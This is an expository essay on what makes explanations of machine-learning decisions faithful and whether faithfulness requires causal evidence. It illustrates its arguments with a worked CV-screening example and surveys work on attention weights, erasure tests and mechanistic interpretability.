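# Faithful explanations of model decisions, and whether they must be causal

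## What is there to explain when a model makes a decision?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as the text of a CV, and returns an output, such as "shortlist" or "reject". Engineers choose the function's general form but don't write it out by hand. A training procedure tunes its many adjustable numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. When such a model turns down a job applicant or a borrower, that person may want to know why, and so may the firm that has to answer for the decision. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain such decisions. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, but they disagree about whether an explanation can be faithful without describing causes.

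In symbols, the model is *f*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the set of inputs and *Y* the set of outputs. For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible answer. When the model is asked for a verdict on a CV, the software around it usually draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can pass a CV on Monday and fail the same CV on Tuesday. An explanation of the verdict therefore mostly has to explain the probability, because the rest is chance.

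In a sense, nothing about a model's decision is hidden, because anyone who has the model's parameters can rerun the computation step by step and get the same probabilities. But Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper that defends a causal view of explainable AI, points out that there are billions of steps and no human could comprehend a record of them all. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything, and the difficulty is deciding what it can leave out and still be correct.

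### The model and the world

Suppose a screening model rejects an applicant whose CV shows no management experience. Explaining why the model rejected her means examining the function it computes to find which parts of the text moved the probability, and by how much. Why she has no management experience, and why people with such experience do better in the job, if they do, are different questions. Their answers depend on careers, employers and labour markets, and would be the same if nobody had built the model. Karimi makes the same distinction. On his account, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about causes in the world, while a question about the weights a model gives to its inputs is about causes inside the model.

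The two are easy to confuse because the same numbers can look like answers to both. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the players in a team, which XAI researchers apply to a model's inputs. Calculating them requires estimating the model's output when only some inputs are known, so researchers have to fill in the rest. They can choose values that usually accompany the known ones, or ignore that relationship. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people, and deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index got no credit when they ignored the relationship between inputs, as one would hope, since the model never used it. It got some credit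 when they preserved the relationship, because heavy people tend to have large waists and the model did use waist circumference.

Neither result is a mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they offer a case for each. A borrower whom a bank has refused wants to know about the bank's model, whatever the truth about creditworthiness. In their test on data from a lending site, they took each applicant's inputs in order of credit and reset them one by one to the average. Predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the method that breaks the link. A cancer biologist cares about genes and hardly at all about the particular model fitted to them. Here Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the method that keeps the link recovered more of the 40, since it spreads credit to genes that travel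 together with the ones the model happened to pick. (That makes it a good way to draw up a list of suspects. It does not convict any of them.)

Body mass index helps predict death, but the model doesn't use it. A model can also use an input that has no direct relationship with the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a loan model that uses age only to remove age-related variation from other, more informative inputs, although age has no direct relationship with default. An explanation that lists age among the model's reasons would be true of the model, but it would mislead a reader who took it for a fact about borrowers.

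Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that relied on SHAP or LIME, the two most popular tools for explaining models from outside. SHAP computes Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated one near a single case. About 42.5% of the studies used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues then ran the tools on simulated data where they knew the true relationships. The explanations looked reasonable on average, but they varied a great deal, and some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlation among the inputs was the main cause of the errors.

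*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) says that the causal structure explanation methods study is the model's own, which has no prior connection with the structure of the world. A faithful explanation describes the model, so if a model rejects people for a foolish reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason. We can still sometimes learn about the world from a model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which the effect of changing a model's input matches a direct cause in real life, and notes that unobserved variables can break this match.

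### Seeing, doing and imagining

Whichever target one has in mind, "why" can refer to several different questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into a hierarchy, often drawn as a ladder. Evidence that is enough to answer a question low on the ladder may not be enough to answer a higher one.

The lowest rung is association, or seeing. It covers questions such as whether the model shortlists people with a business degree more often than people without one. Answering them requires only observational data, meaning inputs and decisions as they happened to occur. The answer is written as a conditional probability, P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), which is the chance of the decision *Y* among cases where *X* is *x*.

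The next kind of question is about intervention, or doing. For example, would the model shortlist more of these CVs if somebody added a business degree to them and changed nothing else? Pearl writes the probability of an outcome under an intervention as P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), where "do" means that an investigator has set the value of *X*, overriding whatever normally determines it. This probability can differ widely from P(*Y* | *X* = *x*). People who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't, but that doesn't show that aspirin causes headaches.

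Counterfactuals, or imagining, are at the top. The model rejected this applicant, but would it have shortlisted her if her CV had listed a business degree? Counterfactuals differ subtly from interventions, as two questions about aspirin show. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates doing with "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates imagining with "Would my headache have subsided, if I had taken an aspirin?" The second question is about a particular headache that is already over, and the answer must be consistent with everything that was true of that headache.

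Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. The investigator infers the background conditions from what actually happened, changes the one thing in question, and recomputes the outcome with the background unchanged. If a model samples its answers at random, the random draw is part of the background, and an investigator who did not record it cannot hold it fixed. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, when they had a language model write matched pairs of synthetic CVs, one with a concept changed and one without. They turned off random sampling because otherwise the two CVs would also have differed by chance.

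In *Position*, a paper on research into the insides of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that results from one rung of the ladder do not justify claims on the rung above. For the lowest step, they reason that if A and B go together, A may cause B, or something else may cause both. Observing more cases of the same sort cannot distinguish these possibilities, but an experiment that changes A can.

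### Causal graphs

To reason about such possibilities, we need a way to write them down. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes the graph as a picture of the data-generating process, which is how the variables came to have the values we see. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another assumes that the first has no direct effect on the second. Adding an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some background noise, turns the graph into a structural causal model. With a complete model, we can compute answers on all three rungs.

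Toker and colleagues drew such a graph for CV screening. In their invented world, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other variables, such as education and work experience. All these concepts affect the text of the CV, which in turn affects the model's prediction. The graph therefore includes both targets of explanation, the world (or at least a stand-in for it) that produces the text and the model that processes it.

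*Causal evidence in health decision making* defines a confounder, one of three named roles in a causal graph, as a variable that causes two others. Confounders cause problems when one of those two is the supposed cause under study and the other is the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for clinicians, gives an example in which a naive reader of the data might conclude that owning bookshelves protects against gum disease. A family's social and economic position is a more likely explanation, since it plausibly affects both whether the family owns bookshelves and its visits to the dentist.

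A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect and transmits the cause's influence. In the graph by Toker and colleagues, education mediates the influence of gender, which is real but indirect.

A collider is a variable that two other variables both cause. It distorts the apparent relationship between them only when someone selects cases by its value. Suppose a firm keeps a CV on file only if the applicant has a business degree or management experience. Everyone on file without the degree must then have the experience, so the two will appear negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among all applicants.

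A variable's place in the causal graph makes it a confounder, a mediator or a collider. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* stresses that the variable's statistical behaviour is not enough to tell which it is. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains why: confounding, mediation and selection on a collider can all produce the same regression coefficient. The arrows in the graph have to come from knowledge of the subject or from experiments.

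Karimi treats a neural network's layers and outputs as the variables of a structural causal model. The equations of this causal model are the network's own computation, so nobody has to guess them, which is unusual for a causal model. But in general, nobody has a version that is small enough to read and whose variables have names people recognise, such as "management experience".

### Logistic regression

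Investigators outside the company that runs a model often have no access to the network at all. They have a record of inputs and decisions, and a standard way to summarise such a record is logistic regression. With two inputs the formula is

log-odds(*Y* = 1) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

Here *Y* = 1 means that the model shortlisted the applicant. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians use log-odds because they can take any value, as can a sum like the one on the right, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

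The number *b*₀ is the log-odds when both inputs are zero. Each of the other coefficients is the change in log-odds that goes with a one-unit increase in its input when the other input stays the same. Few people think in log-odds, so analysts usually raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient to get the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds multiply. In a model of mortality in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, the coefficient for age is 0.05 per year. The odds ratio is *e* to the power 0.05, or about 1.05, so each extra year goes with odds of death about 5% higher. For a yes-or-no input, the odds ratio compares the two groups. In a model of high blood sugar in *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, a family history of diabetes has a coefficient of 0.558, so the odds for patients with that history are about 1.75 times the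 odds for patients without it who are the same age, weight and so on.

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. When a probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds rise from 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 4, but the event is only 1.6 times as likely.

Taken by itself, a logistic regression coefficient describes only an association, the bottom rung of the ladder. In observational data, it compares the odds of an outcome between people who differ by one unit in one input and are alike in the others. Textbooks often say that the odds "would increase" if the input "were increased" by one unit with the others held fixed, which suggests an intervention, although nobody has changed or fixed anything. The formula doesn't specify a causal direction or represent an intervention, and the odds ratio between two yes-or-no variables is the same whichever one we call the cause.

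### A thousand CVs

Suppose a firm uses a language model to screen 1,000 CVs. We consider two concepts, whether a CV shows management experience (E) and whether it lists a degree from a top business school (B). We know how the model behaves because we built it. It decides at random whether to shortlist each CV, with probability 0.8 if the CV shows management experience and 0.2 if it does not, and it ignores the degree. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the proportion shortlisted in each group matches that probability exactly.

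| CV shows | Applicants | Shortlisted | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and B | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| E only | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B only | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Neither | 400 | 80 | 20% |

An investigator who does not know the rule might have only a list of who holds the degree and who was shortlisted. The model shortlisted 340 of the 500 applicants with the degree (68%) and 160 of the 500 without it (32%). If the investigator guessed that everyone with the degree was shortlisted and everyone else was rejected, the guess would be correct for 680 of the 1,000 applicants, even though the degree did not affect any of the decisions.

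## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process language, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The degree rule is not faithful, because the model ignores the degree. A recruiter might well find it plausible, though, because it matches most of the decisions and because top business schools admit able people, so a model that favours their graduates sounds sensible.

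Developers can train a second component to write a sentence justifying each of a model's decisions, using justifications that people wrote as examples. The sentences will be plausible because they sound like reasons a person would give, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model's reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation shows how the model arrived at its prediction. The judge would probably discount an absurd explanation, but a convincing one that is false may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no sign that it is wrong.

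Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people what they think of an explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this can't work for faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against reasons that people have marked as correct, because a model may have decided for a bad reason that nobody would have marked.

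Nor does it help to check whether people make better decisions when they have the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. (People can still check an explanation against a model whose workings they know. That is how we know the degree rule is false.)

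### Same decisions, same reasoning?

Any other test of faithfulness needs some idea of when two reasoning processes count as the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers were using.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It supports a measure called fidelity, which is how often a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate the original) gives the same output as the original. The degree rule has a fidelity of 68%. A rule that shortlists exactly the applicants who show management experience has a fidelity of 80%, matching 800 of the 1,000 decisions.

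These percentages can mislead when a model draws its answers at random. If a perfect copy of the screening model made its own draws, it would agree with the original with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for an applicant with management experience, and the result is the same for an applicant without it. The perfect copy would therefore have an expected fidelity of 68%, no better than the degree rule. Comparing probabilities instead of draws avoids the problem, because the copy's probabilities match the original's exactly. An explanation that gives 0.68 to everyone with the degree and 0.32 to everyone else is off by 0.19 on average.

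When an explanation is not itself a model that can be run, researchers can measure its simulatability, which is how well people predict the original model's output from the input and the explanation. Suppose ten people read a CV that lists a degree but no management experience, along with an explanation that the model looks for management experience. If nine of them correctly predict a rejection, the score is 90%. It makes sense to compare this score with that of people who saw only the CV, since some would guess correctly without the explanation. An explanation that simply stated the model's output would score 100%.

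Fidelity and simulatability require only observed outputs. This makes them easy to measure but limits what they can establish, because the model assumption holds in only one direction. If two models use the same process, including the same random draws, they must give the same outputs, so a surrogate that gives different outputs can't have the process exactly right. But two models that give the same outputs may use different processes. For example, one program can add *a* and *b* and square the sum, while another gets the same output for every input by adding *a*², 2*ab* and *b*².

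Jacovi and Goldberg derive another test from the unsafe half. Under this test, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly described both of these programs would therefore fail.

The problem is worse when the evidence is a limited set of past cases. Of the 1,000 applicants, 800 have either both the degree and management experience or neither. On those 800 CVs the two rules make identical predictions, and both have a fidelity of 80%. An investigator could not tell which rule describes the model by counting matches within that group.

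The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers can therefore take pairs of similar inputs with similar outputs and check that the explanations are similar too. They can do this by observation alone, using pairs that already exist, or they can intervene to create a pair, for example by adding a constant to the inputs in a way that leaves the decision unchanged.

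This assumption can fail as well. A model might shortlist anyone with five years' experience and, failing that, anyone with a good reference. Two applicants with good references, one with five years' experience and the other a month short, would both be shortlisted, but for different reasons, so faithful explanations would have to differ. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the test is also hard to apply to text, because words don't change by small amounts. Even a one-word edit, such as changing "managed" to "never managed", can greatly change the meaning.

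### Erasing the evidence

Many explanations of language models are heat maps, which give each word or phrase an importance score. They rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse this assumption, but it suggests a test called erasure, in which we delete the words an explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes.

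DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned erasure into two measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of extracts from the input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the model's original answer when the extract is deleted. A large fall suggests that the extract influenced the answer. Sufficiency is the fall in that probability when everything except the extract is deleted, so a small fall suggests that the extract is enough on its own. DeYoung and colleagues also scored how well the extracts matched passages that people had marked as evidence, but they treated that as a measure of plausibility.

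We can apply both measures to a CV that shows management experience and lists the degree. The screening model shortlists it with probability 0.8.

| Extract | Probability without the extract | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the extract | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management experience | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Business degree | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Four deletions from one CV give the right answer, which 800 past decisions could not, because erasure is an intervention. The investigator changes part of the input and runs the model again, so the degree and the experience no longer have to appear together. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore already causal measures, even when researchers don't describe them that way.

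Deletion tests can still mislead when the parts of an input don't contribute independently. Suppose a different model shortlists with probability 0.8 if a CV shows either management experience or the degree, and with probability 0.2 if it shows neither. For a CV with both, deleting either one changes nothing, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.6. A heat map with one score per line can't show this well. Deletion can also leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and some of the change in output may then be due to the text being unusual.

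### The dispute over attention

In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether a common kind of heat map, which shows a model's attention weights, was an explanation. The models they studied turned each word of a text into a list of numbers, then made a prediction from a weighted average of these lists. The attention weights are the weights in that average. Because they are positive and add up to one, they can look like a record of which words the model relied on.

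*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as the effect of deleting each word. It also argues that different weights should lead to different predictions, since otherwise they would explain the same prediction equally well.

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and a measure based on gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each input, was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On one set of newsgroup posts it was only 0.08. In a negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found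 other weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative attention weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights, and the rest of the model learned to work with that part. Jain and Wallace had chosen replacement weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

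They then trained whole models to imitate the originals' predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To compare the original and imitating models' weights, they gave each set to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.905. Equal weights for every word gave 0.863, and the imitating models' weights gave 0.700.

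That result shows that the original weights weren't arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they were faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the weights as capturing a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. If the weights help a second model judge film reviews, they indicate which words matter for that task, but not whether the first model relied on those words.

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers use "explanation" for a plausible reconstruction that need not be faithful. On that definition, several explanations can be acceptable at once, and the way to assess them is to ask people. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the existence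 of alternative weights gives anyone who wants the one faithful account a reason for caution.

Other work on the factual question has mostly supported caution. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained models and concluded that attention predicts importance only "noisily". DeYoung and colleagues, who included both Jain and Wallace, suggested that this is because the numbers for each word already contain information from its neighbours by the time the model applies the weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they were told to avoid, found that attention to the forbidden word was almost the same whether or not the model used it. The study treats attention as showing where information is sent, which need not be where the model uses it.

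### Matching the steps

If identical outputs can come from different processes, a stricter definition has to consider the process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose one for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's. Researchers who isolate the part of a network that performs a task often report faithfulness in the behavioural sense.

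Their definition uses activations, the values that a network computes at each stage, or layer, as it processes an input. Let *xᵢ* be the activations at layer *i*, and let *sᵢ* be the values that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that *sᵢ* matches *xᵢ* at every layer.

Suppose a small network adds *a* and *b* in its first layer and squares the sum in its second. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, its activations are 5 and then 25. The explanation "add, then square" gives the same values. An explanation that computes *a*², 2*ab* and *b*² and then adds them also ends at 25, but its first step gives 4, 12 and 9 instead of 5. Both explanations are behaviourally faithful because they match the network's output, but only "add, then square" is explanatorily faithful, because it also matches the intermediate step.

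This definition requires access to the network's internals but, as written, doesn't require intervening on them. Suppose the screening model were a network whose first layer recorded both management experience and the degree, and whose output depended only on the experience. Suppose also that an explanation had the same first layer but an output that depended only on the degree. For the 800 applicants who have both or neither, the explanation would match the model's values at every layer and still be wrong about what caused the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere in the paper that explanatory faithfulness requires matching the model's causal structure, and matching values on ordinary inputs can't guarantee that. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which Ayonrinde co-wrote, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) say that comparing an explanation with a model on naturally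 occurring data measures agreement in what we observe, and that the comparison must include data from interventions to ensure that the explanation is causally faithful.

The definition also assumes that there is something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each model has only one. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons and other things nobody can see. According to that argument, the success of scientific theories at predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth. Neural networks also succeed on new data, so they infer that the networks' internal structures reflect something real. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation keeps predicting the activations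 at every layer, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

This is a reasonable argument that successful explanations have got something right. I don't think it shows that only one account can be right, since two different accounts might predict the same activations. *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's next paper (2025), describes a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. One or both explanations may be mistaken, so there could still be a single true account, but the case shows that researchers can't assume they have found it just because their explanation seems to work.

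Layers may also be the wrong units. Gauderis and colleagues note that engineers can often spread a computation over several layers or compress it into fewer without changing the result. An explanation might therefore have the right steps in the right order but not match the layers. They propose comparing an explanation with functional parts of the model instead, which requires someone to decide first what those parts are.

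### Faithful enough

Any explanation that people can use leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it must therefore differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and that researchers who look for counterexamples will keep finding them. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

Their argument goes slightly too far, because one sentence describes our screening model completely. But we made that model simple on purpose. For a large neural network, we can reasonably expect some mismatch, and its size and location matter more than whether it exists. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for only some models, tasks or regions of the input. Gauderis and colleagues require each part of the explanation to reproduce the corresponding part of the model to within a tolerance that the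 user chooses.

An average score can hide large errors for some applicants. The degree-based explanation is off by 0.19 on average, but by 0.12 for the 800 applicants who have both the degree and the experience or have neither, and by 0.48 for the other 200. An error of 0.48 is large enough to turn a probable shortlisting into a probable rejection, so the explanation would badly mislead an applicant with management experience and no degree.

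Order-faithfulness is a less demanding standard. It requires only that an explanation put changes to the input in the right order of importance, regardless of the size of the errors. The degree-based explanation fails this standard too, because it ranks the degree above the experience.

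## Why do critics say that a faithful explanation must be causal?

Much of the critics' case rests on the fact that different processes can produce the same decisions. When they do, critics argue, only causal information can show which process the model used.

### Two screeners

Suppose the 200 applicants with only management experience or only the business degree had never applied. The screening model, which uses only the experience, shortlists 320 of the 400 applicants with both and 80 of the 400 with neither. A second screener that used only the degree, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, would shortlist the same numbers from each group.

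An investigator can't tell these screeners apart by fitting a surrogate to their decisions. In a logistic regression with one coefficient for experience (*b*₁) and one for the degree (*b*₂), the applicants with neither determine the intercept *b*₀, which is −1.39, the log-odds of 0.2. The applicants with both determine the sum *b*₁ + *b*₂, which is 2.77, but nothing determines how that sum is divided. The surrogate fits both screeners perfectly whether the sum goes entirely to experience, entirely to the degree, or half to each. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions together determine its value, so the sum is identifiable here but the separate coefficients are not.

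Editing one field of a CV removes the difficulty.

| CV given to the screener | Probability if it reads experience | Probability if it reads the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both, with the degree deleted | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both, with the experience deleted | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An investigator who sees only verdicts has to run the edited CV several times, because each verdict is partly chance, but ten runs can be enough. If the CV without the degree is shortlisted eight times and rejected twice, that result is 4,096 times as likely from the screener that reads experience as from the other screener.

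Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, give a formal version of the same argument, using models that classify people in photographs as attractive or not. One model uses the smile, and another uses whatever made the person smile, which leaves its own trace in the image. The smile and its cause always occur together in the data, so the models give the same result for every photograph. But if a smiling person weren't smiling, the first model would no longer classify them as attractive, while the second still would. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for models that work directly from the image, observational data is never enough to answer such a counterfactual question, whatever the causal relations among the features.

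The argument is sound, but it applies only when the inputs vary together. With the 200 mixed applicants back in the data, observation is enough to distinguish our two screeners, because one shortlists 80% of the people who have only the experience and the other shortlists 20% of them. Critics therefore also have to claim that real inputs often vary together. That is easy to believe for text, since anything a CV mentions tends to come with a certain vocabulary, length and layout. Joshi and colleagues make the point about sentiment and topic, which an investigator can't separate without seeing one change while the other stays the same. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference.

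The wrong explanation does no harm to someone who only wants to forecast decisions, as long as experience and the degree remain correlated. The mistake starts to matter when the pool of applicants changes, or when a rejected applicant asks what she should have done differently.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward puts questions like hers at the centre of explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed under interventions on the factors the explanation cites. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

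On an older, less demanding account, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, *X* explains *Y* if and only if P(*Y* | *X*) differs from P(*Y*). They note that, by this standard, the number of shark attacks could explain ice cream sales. The business degree would also explain the decisions on the original thousand CVs, because the model shortlisted 50% of all applicants and 68% of those with the degree. The degree would not explain the decisions by Woodward's standard, because the model would still shortlist 50% of applicants if an investigator added the degree to every CV or deleted it from every CV.

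Karimi makes the most ambitious claim of this kind, that having the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurately and completely answering six questions that people ask of explainable AI. Two of the questions are about the data, two are about the model's workings and two are about particular decisions. Sufficiency is fairly uncontroversial, since a complete causal model yields the answer to any question on Pearl's ladder.

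The necessity half of the theorem shows less than it appears to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. He also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gets at least one question wrong. He defends the theorem as the statement of an ideal, comparable to the best possible classifier, which engineers approximate but never have. That seems reasonable, but an applicant usually has only one of the six questions, and a model that is wrong elsewhere can still answer hers correctly.

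Her question, "What if I had a business degree?", is also ambiguous. It could mean adding a line to the CV, or having gone to business school, which might have led to management experience as well. Hwang and colleagues show that the second kind of question can be impossible to answer even for an investigator who knows exactly which features a model uses. One of their models rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. To work out what the model would have decided without the smile, the investigator has to know how high the cheekbones would have looked, and causal accounts that fit the same data can give different answers. They prove that observational data settles the question only when the model uses no other feature that the changed one influences. To explain the model alone faithfully, it is enough to show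 how its decision changes when the CV is edited.

Woodward's argument gives a good reason to want causal information about a model's inputs, but less reason to want it about the model's internal steps. Suppose one program adds *a* and *b* and squares the sum, while another adds *a*², 2*ab* and *b*². Both give the same output for every input, so an account of either one answers every what-if question about the inputs of both. The difference appears only when someone changes an intermediate step. For example, replacing the sum 5 with 6 in the first program changes its answer from 25 to 36.

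### What the word "mechanistic" commits researchers to

Some philosophers of science hold that an explanation has to include the steps that produce a result. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), describe a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a result. On their account, explaining the result means showing how the parts bring it about, from the starting conditions to the end.

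Craver later used the nerve impulse to distinguish this kind of explanation from a model that merely fits the data. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the electrical impulse in a nerve fibre very accurately. They warned that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind when writing the equations. Biologists later found the protein channels that open and close to let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Craver thought the equations mostly described the impulse, and that the channels supplied much of the missing explanation.

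David Kaplan and Craver made this a requirement in 2011. They held that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. For a program that adds and then squares, "add, then square" meets the requirement, but the expanded formula doesn't, even though it always gives the right answer.

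Joshi and colleagues argue that when researchers in mechanistic interpretability adopted the word "mechanistic", they also adopted its causal commitments. Researchers who say that one component of a network mediates a behaviour, or that another controls a capability, are making a claim about causal influence inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this commitment openly. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it follows the process step by step from input to output, in a causal chain with no unexplained gaps.

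Even a word as mild as "represents" turns out to be partly causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, which they take from work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Applied to our example, they require that

- the activations carry information about whether a CV shows management experience;
- the model uses that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task;
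- inserting the information during a run on a CV without management experience makes the model more likely to treat the CV as having it.

An investigator can check the first condition by observation. The other two require interventions.

This is a good argument against researchers who claim to have found a mechanism and offer only a correlation, but it applies only to people who make that claim. A bank that publishes a surrogate as a summary of past decisions makes no claim about mechanisms. Critics who want to rule out the bank's summary as an explanation need an argument that doesn't depend on how the bank describes it.

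### A theorem about ranking

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, offer one in the form of a theorem. It concerns the causal concept effect, the change in a model's output when an investigator changes one concept by intervention. For a model *f* and a concept *C* that goes from value *c* to value *c′*,

effect(*C*) = average of *f* under do(*C* = *c′*) − average of *f* under do(*C* = *c*)

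In our screening model, the effect of adding management experience is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the effect of adding the degree is 0.

An explanation method gives each change a score. The method is order-faithful if, for changes to two concepts *C*₁ and *C*₂,

average score of *C*₁ > average score of *C*₂ if and only if effect(*C*₁) > effect(*C*₂)

where the averages are over the datasets that the same process could have produced. Gat and colleagues regard order-faithfulness as a necessary condition for faithfulness, since a method that puts a weaker influence above a stronger one has misdescribed the model's reasoning. They give the example of a hiring model, where people need to know whether gender counts for more than experience. (The effects keep their signs, so a change that lowers the probability by 0.6 ranks below a change that does nothing. Anyone who wants a ranking by size has to allow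 for that.)

Passing this test in a single case is not hard. Suppose a method compares the share of CVs shortlisted when a concept is present with the share shortlisted when it is absent. On the thousand CVs, it scores experience at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the degree at 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The degree's score is badly wrong, but the two concepts are in the right order. The theorem is about which methods can guarantee the right order.

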